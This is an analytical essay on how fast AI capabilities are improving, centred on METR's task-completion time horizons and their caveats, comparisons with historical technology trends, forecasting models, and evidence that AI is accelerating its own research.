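METR expresses capability in human working time. It pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which can be written as

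chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster than people do.

METR first reported in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3x a year. METR (2026) revised the tasks in January 2026 and found faster growth in recent years.

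METR's latest results, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), cover a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows 10x a year.

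| Source and task set | Period covered | Doubling time | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3x |
| METR, original tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6x |
| METR, tasks revised in January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| METR, tasks revised in January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |
| METR, November 2026 update (Faisal) | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10x |

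Task length has a true zero, so these multiples, unlike ECI points, can at least be written beside those for aircraft or computers.

### What the horizon depends on

The choice of tasks affects the measured rate. When METR revised its tasks, the estimated growth in task length for models released since 2023 rose from 4.6x to 6.9x a year, although most of the models were the same. The revision lowered the estimated task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

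Long tasks are scarce because people take so long to complete them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR warned that this set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Estimates of the longest time horizons are uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When METR (2026) left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell to just over seven hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies a similar method to different tasks, estimates 38 hours for the same model.

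The yearly growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. If everyone METR hired had taken twice as long, every horizon would double and the growth rate would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation.

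An error that differs between short and long tasks could distort the estimated growth rate more. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a small, biased sample of people. If the people who attempted the hardest tasks were also the most skilled, those tasks would seem shorter than they should, and METR would underestimate growth. If experts overestimate the length of tasks that nobody has been timed on, METR would overestimate growth.

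A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could also change for tasks longer than those METR had tested.

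### The choice of success rate

A worker who fails half the time is of little use for many jobs. The formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which roughly matches METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon is 1.2 hours at 80% success and 20 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is extrapolated from the curve. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

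The choice of success rate affects the length of the horizon far more than how fast it grows. If β is the same for every model, the horizon at each success rate is a constant multiple of h, so all the horizons grow equally fast. METR found that curves with one shared β predicted unseen results better than curves with a separate β for each model, and that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

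### Different fields and real work

Horizons differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. One of the METR study's lead authors put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

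The length of tasks AI can complete also has no single growth rate, even in work where answers are easy to check. In science, mathematics and software, METR found doubling times of two to six months, which is growth of 64x to 4x a year.

AI models perform worse on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

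*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from the ECI gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold.

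The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, so extrapolation error may explain part of the gap. Real requests can also be impossible to fulfil, and if more than a fifth of them are, no model can reach 80% success at any task length. Still, a gap of more than thirtyfold makes it unsafe to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to a model.

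### Whether a task twice as long is worth twice as much

METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, so task lengths can't be added together the way lumen-hours can. A model that completes ten-hour tasks can do some work that no number of models limited to one-hour tasks could do, but it may be no better than they are at doing many one-hour tasks.

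Lewis argues that the exponential growth in task length may partly reflect how people work, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child might take minutes over a multiplication that an adult remembers at once, and an adult might need weeks of study to solve a problem that takes a doctoral student an hour. If time rises with difficulty in this way, steady gains in ability would produce this exponential growth.

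Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, had one of 719. Lewis also points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, the later model would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, the step was only 1.3 doublings, which seems more plausible.

But employers do pay for work by the hour, so task length might measure economic value better than it measures intelligence. Lewis doubts this too, citing METR's studies of software engineers. As horizons grew from about one hour to about five, the effect of AI tools on engineers' productivity went from roughly −20% to +20%. Productivity with AI therefore rose about 1.5x while the horizon rose 5x. If usefulness is proportional to the horizon raised to a power a, then

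a = ln 1.5 / ln 5 ≈ 0.25

With that exponent, a horizon that grows 10x a year multiplies engineers' productivity by only about 1.8 each year. Two results with many caveats can't establish the exponent, and the studies may have missed some ways AI is useful. METR warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A model may need help half as often, but its failures become more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

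### Aircraft speed and chess ratings

Aircraft speed is easy to measure, but doubling it does not halve a passenger's total travel time. If a journey takes four hours in the air and two on the ground, doubling the aircraft's speed shortens it from six hours to four, so the passenger travels only 1.5 times as fast. Likewise, an AI model that can complete longer tasks speeds up only the part of a job that it does, while people still have to explain the task and check the result.

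The aircraft distance record also shows how fast a measure can grow from a very low start. It rose about 15x a year between the Wrights' flights of December 1903 and October 1905, while AI's task horizon now grows about 10x a year. By this comparison AI's pace isn't unprecedented, although the Wrights' pace lasted less than two years and the task horizon has been multiplying since 2019.

The horizon's long-run growth rate depends less on its starting point. METR's lead author says it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was half a second or three seconds. If the rate is calculated from only GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 320 minutes in METR's January estimate, it is 4.8x a year starting from half a second and 3.7x starting from three seconds. The two rates would differ less if a line were fitted to all the models.

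Chess ratings measure strength only because they translate into odds of winning. Grace found that chess programs gained 50 points a year, which multiplied their odds of beating a fixed opponent by 1.33 each year. AI's odds of solving a Tier 4 problem were multiplied by 300 each year. These figures don't show that AI improved faster at mathematics than programs did at chess, because the odds depend on how sharply each test separates strong from weak performers.

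In chess, the odds of winning are at least close to what players care about. Even so, Lewis notes that the best programs would never lose to a person, however many games they played, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. Most work has no opponent, so someone has to decide separately how much a better answer is worth.

### Evidence that progress has sped up

Benchmark scores and task lengths are more useful for measuring changes in AI's own pace than for comparing AI with earlier technologies, because each measure puts AI models on a single scale. The rate of increase in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) more than doubled with reasoning models, and the doubling time for METR's task lengths fell from about seven months to less than four.

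Changes in the tests may explain both speed-ups. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. These benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Similarly, METR's shortest tasks come from a different collection than its longer ones, and progress appears to accelerate at the point where measurement shifts to the longer tasks. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since AI could have sped up at the same time as the tests changed.

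WeirdML supports Lewis's doubts because it uses the same kind of task throughout. Models' time horizon on it grew 4.8x in the year to June 2024 and about 6x a year from then until February 2026. The difference between these rates is small compared with the uncertainty, since the estimate for GPT-4 in 2023 ranges from 4 to 51 minutes.

METR's results are harder to explain this way. On the revised tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a growth rate of 4.3x a year. Over the next year it grew 12x, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The slower period covers most of the range from 2 to 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found unusually easy to cross, so correcting for that would lower the earlier rate and make the speed-up larger. With the lowest plausible horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the later rate is 5.3x a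 year, still slightly faster than before.

Progress may have sped up again since October 2025. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's investigation of Anthropic found that capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x. The earlier period already includes a year of reasoning models, so the switch to those models can't easily explain the change.

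Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for that finding. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Progress on tests has probably sped up since 2024, but there is much weaker evidence that gains in AI's usefulness for ordinary work have sped up equally.

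## Whether AI's speed is that of a young technology, and how long it can last

Most of the historical rates are averages over a technology's whole record, including its slow years, whereas AI's rates come from its recent past. If technologies generally improve fastest when they are new, AI may be ahead only because it is young. It would then be fairer to compare AI with aircraft before the First World War or solar cells in the 1960s, and its progress would probably slow later.

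### Early and late rates

Funk and Magee (2015) studied 13 technologies based on recent science and found that technologies can improve a great deal before anyone sells them. In *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology), Funk attributes most of the rapid improvement to new materials that made better use of a physical effect. Lafond and colleagues cite the study as evidence against relying on experience curves, which link improvement to cumulative production, because a product that nobody makes in quantity has hardly any. But fast early progress doesn't show that technologies slow down with age. Showing that requires comparing early and late rates of improvement for the same technology.

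| Technology | Early period | Yearly multiple | Later period | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light intensity record | 1960–1976 | 4.2x | 1976–1995 | 1.0x |
| Aircraft speed record | 1903–1913 | 1.16x | 1913–1939 | 1.05x |
| Solar modules, split at 1980 | 1956–1980 | 1.20x | 1980–2013 | 1.11x |
| Solar modules, split at 1976 | 1956–1976 | 1.15x | 1976–2019 | 1.14x |
| Electronic computing | 1945–1965 | 1.55x | 1985–2006 | 1.96x |

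The clearest case of slowing is the laser. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), lasers raised the greatest intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but the record did not rise for the next 19. Growth over all 35 years averaged 1.9x a year, less than half the early rate. This record tracks the best result achieved at any cost, so the comparable record in AI is the largest training run, which grew 5.1x a year for almost 13 years.

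Whether solar module prices fell faster early on depends on where the early period ends. Farmer and Lafond give a price of about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, and a fall of about 10% a year since 1980. The price must therefore have fallen by about 17% a year before 1980, a factor of about 1.20. Our World in Data's prices, split at 1976 instead, show almost no slowing. Prices fell unusually fast in the late 1970s, so including those years in either period makes its average fall faster.

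Improvement often slows as a technology ages, but computing's sped up and was fastest in its fifth decade as an electronic technology. Farmer and Lafond note that long-run studies of computers find that the rate of improvement rises over time, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over 50 years or less.

### How old AI is

AI is 70 years old if counted from the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where the field got its name. Its training compute grew only 1.3x to 1.6x a year until about 2010 and has grown fivefold a year since, for a lifetime average of about 1.8x to 2.1x a year. On this count, youth can't explain AI's speed, because the fast growth began when the field was over 50 years old.

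AI is 14 years old if counted from AlexNet in 2012, or eight if counted from 2018, when OpenAI trained its first GPT model. The price of a fixed AI capability is falling 5x to 13x a year, which is fast even compared with other technologies at a similar age. In 1959, 14 years after the start of Nordhaus's electronic era, the cost of a calculation was improving about 1.5x a year. Solar modules in 1970 were improving by no more than about 1.2x a year.

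The later starting dates also make the argument partly circular. People choose 2012 because rapid progress began then, and any technology dated from the start of its boom will look fast when young. By the same rule, DNA sequencing would date from 2007, when the new machines arrived, and its rapid progress ended within five years. A technology's age predicts something only if people can choose its starting date without looking at how fast it improved afterwards.

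### The case for a constant rate

Farmer and Lafond's model, a random walk with constant drift and accumulating shocks, does not take a technology's age into account. If a shortage doubles a product's price, a model with a fixed trend line predicts that the price will return to the line, while the random walk predicts the usual yearly fall from the new, higher price. Solar module prices behaved more like the fixed-trend model after the silicon shortage of the mid-2000s, but across many technologies Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better, especially over short periods.

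They tested it by forecasting from each past year in turn, using the five most recent yearly changes to estimate the drift, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicts, once they allowed for one year's shock tending to carry over into the next. They acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but say this doesn't happen often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

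This is weaker evidence against slowing than it looks. Because the method re-estimates the drift from the latest five years, it can follow a gradual slowdown without large errors. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 yearly prices. Of the 53 technologies in the model, 39 are chemicals and metals, and many of those series stop around 1970 only because the data come from a book published in 1972. The test shows that a recent trend is a decent guide to the next several years, but it can't show that a technology improves as fast when it is 60 years old as it did at 10.

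Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable, a result that matters more for AI. For a technology with improvement rate k, the typical yearly shock is about 0.02 + 0.76k, which accounts for 87% of the variation in their data. Sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies, had a k of 0.84 and a typical shock of 0.83, so an ordinary bad year could cancel about a year's progress.

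If the price of a fixed AI capability has shocks of only that size, three years of data leave k uncertain by 0.83/√3, or 0.48. Roodman's 13x a year could then easily be anywhere from 8x to 21x. A two-year forecast would be a 169-fold fall in price, give or take a factor of 4.6. Roodman's estimate combines five benchmarks, which averages out some of the noise, but not shocks that affect every benchmark at once, such as a price war. If shocks also keep growing with k, as they do in Farmer and Lafond's data, the true range is much wider.

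### Experience and age

Under Wright's law, a young technology can improve quickly even if its learning rate never changes, because an industry that has made few units can double its cumulative output in months. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, its cumulative output after t years is growing at a continuous rate of 1/t. Since k = b·g, its rate of cost improvement, k, is b/t. With solar's b of 0.32, k would be 0.064 after five years and 0.016 after twenty. Solar prices kept falling without this slowdown because output kept growing by about 40% a year.

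Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law in the same way that Farmer and Lafond had tested the time trend. They related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative output, estimated the relationship from five years of changes, and forecast the rest. Their expected squared error is

σ²·(τ + (τ²/m)·F²/(P² + s²))

where σ, τ and m are the shock size, the forecast length and the number of past changes, P and F are the average growth of cumulative output in the past and the future, and s is how much past growth fluctuated. If output grows steadily, F equals P and s is zero, which is why the two laws then forecast equally well.

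Lafond and colleagues' test assumed that future output was known, which gave Wright's law an advantage that no real forecaster has. They add that causation can run from price to output, since falling prices lead people to buy more. Alberth found in 2008 that experience curves were vastly superior to a time trend, but the results of Lafond and colleagues don't support that.

### S-curves and plateaus

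Other students of technology expect improvement to follow an S-curve and flatten as the technology nears a limit. The usual equation is the logistic one, in which the rate of improvement at performance Q is

k = r·(1 − Q/L)

where r is the initial rate and L is the limit. At 1% of the limit, k is still 99% of r, so the record looks like a plain exponential. Even at 10% of the limit, the rate has dropped by only a tenth. Past data therefore reveal very little about how far away the limit is.

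The faster a technology improves, the less warning there is of a slowdown. At an initial rate of 1.15x a year, going from a tenth of the limit to half takes about 16 years. At 5x a year it takes 16 months, and at 13x about ten months. If AI is on an S-curve of this kind, its price or training data could still look exponential about a year before the rate halved.

AI Impacts looked for plateaus in 11 long records, including the speed of cars, the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the efficiency of steam plants. It found 23 periods of progress, lasting 5 to 78 years (20 on average), and 18 plateaus, lasting 5 to 53 years (21 on average). It identified them by eye. By its dates, progress resumed after about two thirds of the plateaus. The record height of structures, for example, stopped rising in 1963 and started again 46 years later.

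Periods of progress have lasted from 5 to 78 years, so the average of 20 is almost no help in predicting when AI might stall. The suggested causes of stalls are more useful, and include physical limits, limits to the size of the system, changes in prices, regulation, and research money moving elsewhere, as happened in the Second World War. Devendra Sahal, who worked out the link between Moore's and Wright's laws, proposed another cause in 1981. Engineers refine a basic design, which Sahal called a technological guidepost, until they reach the best version of it, and progress then stalls until there is a new design.

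These findings conflict with Farmer and Lafond's less than they seem to, because Farmer and Lafond use costs per unit, while AI Impacts mostly uses records such as speed, height and span, and includes no prices. Such records often rise because someone builds something bigger. Builders can stop making taller towers and still learn to make ordinary ones more cheaply. If the same holds for AI, the size of the largest training run is more likely to level off than the price of a fixed capability is.

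### Which technologies leave a record

Farmer and Lafond collected 66 series but modelled only 53, dropping 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. Those 13 included crude oil, refined cane sugar, American corn and nuclear electricity, the last of which had become more expensive. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of improving technologies. But the same test would also exclude a technology that improved for a while and then stalled for long enough, so the remaining 53 are bound to look steadier than technologies in general.

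Farmer and Lafond also chose series mainly by availability, which favours products that stayed on sale. AI Impacts' collection is skewed the other way, because it gathers examples of progress stopping, from Sahal's 1981 book and the organisation's own study of sudden jumps. It doesn't estimate how common plateaus are among all technologies.

People compare AI with other technologies because it has recently improved quickly, so this comparison also has a selection bias. When someone picks the fastest-improving of many noisy series, part of its lead is usually luck, and its improvement tends to slow over the next few years. The bias is largest when records are short and volatile, as they are for most measures of AI.

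### What each view predicts for AI

Growth in some of AI's inputs, such as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, has already slowed. Revenue growth has not slowed, and neither has growth in capability, judging by the faster rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the growth in leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x so far in 2026.

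Revenue growth could have risen without any company speeding up. Todd observes that OpenAI has grown 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share increases. If one company with 80% of revenue grows 3.5x a year and another with 20% grows 10x, their combined revenue grows 4.8x in the first year, 6.2x in the second and 7.9x in the third. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it accounts for most of the total.

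In Farmer and Lafond's model, the best forecast is that each measure will keep improving at its recent rate, with wide margins of error. Wright's law implies that AI chips will improve more slowly if their sales grow more slowly. If progress follows S-curves, rates should hold until a design nears its limit, then drop quickly, then recover if someone finds a new design. The switch to reasoning models in late 2024 fits that pattern, since this new design came with a faster rise in the capability index.

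AI's record is too short to show which of these views is right. They differ most on what happens when spending stops growing, which hasn't happened yet.

### AI that improves AI

All of these forecasts assume that AI is like other technologies. The main argument against this is that AI now does part of the research that improves it, which no lamp or aircraft could do.

A simple model shows what this changes. Let S be the level of AI software. Suppose that better AI raises research effort in proportion to S^λ, and that each further percentage gain gets harder in proportion to S^β. The rate of improvement is then

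k = c·S^(λ − β)

where c is a constant. For a lamp, λ is zero, so k falls unless people add researchers. Bloom and colleagues found this even for chips, where keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If λ equals β, AI improves at a constant rate without extra people. If λ is larger than β, k keeps rising, and no historical average is a guide to it.

Chips are a partial precedent, because engineers have long designed new ones on computers built from old ones. But people still did most of the thinking, so λ was small. For AI, λ depends on how much of the research AI can do.

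In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of this, the ability to choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting text for training a language model. The model under test only proposed experiments. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computation. At least two human experts, from a group of 24 who had worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attempted each problem under the same conditions.

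The score is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a result, divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4 had scored 0.03. The best models' score doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), so its growth rose from 1.8x to 16x a year.

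Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, ignoring how long they took. This measure has doubled every 14.6 months, or grown 1.8x a year, with no acceleration. The two measures can differ because the last hours of a run usually add little, so a model that does slightly better than the expert passes the expert's final score early, which counts as a large saving of time. The sixteenfold rate is therefore better evidence of how much more AI can get from a fixed supply of chips than of how much better its discoveries are.

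Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submitted solutions and about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, and it found no inventions, meaning components absent from the published literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either, so the lack of invention doesn't put the models behind people on these tasks. The tasks may also make AI look better than it is, because solutions can be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tried dropped to about half their usual ratio or less, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect.

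Choosing which problems to work on may be harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agree with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own progress is METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation, interviewed about 15 employees and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean that progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. But the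 estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4x when models from other companies are included.

Cotra notes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Jaffe and Sherburn did a similar exercise, which they call a naive extrapolation and not a forecast. When they put their doubling time into an existing model of AI progress, the model's probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway improvement rose from 51% to 88%.

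*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the objection that research also needs experiments. On this view, as researchers use up the easy ideas, each new one takes more experiments, so progress slows if the supply of chips is fixed. In the model above, a shortage of chips lowers λ. TasteVal is relevant because choosing experiments well gets more research out of the same chips. But a one-off doubling of efficiency only doubles the effective supply, so efficiency has to keep improving. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

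In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt that AI can yet do the open-ended part of research. They argue that most tests of self-improvement use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their own first test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents.

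Kapoor and colleagues claim more broadly that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years, and shortening them requires changing how regulators work. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their argument is therefore a reason to expect a longer wait between an improvement in a model and its effects on medicine or the economy, but not a lower k for AI itself.
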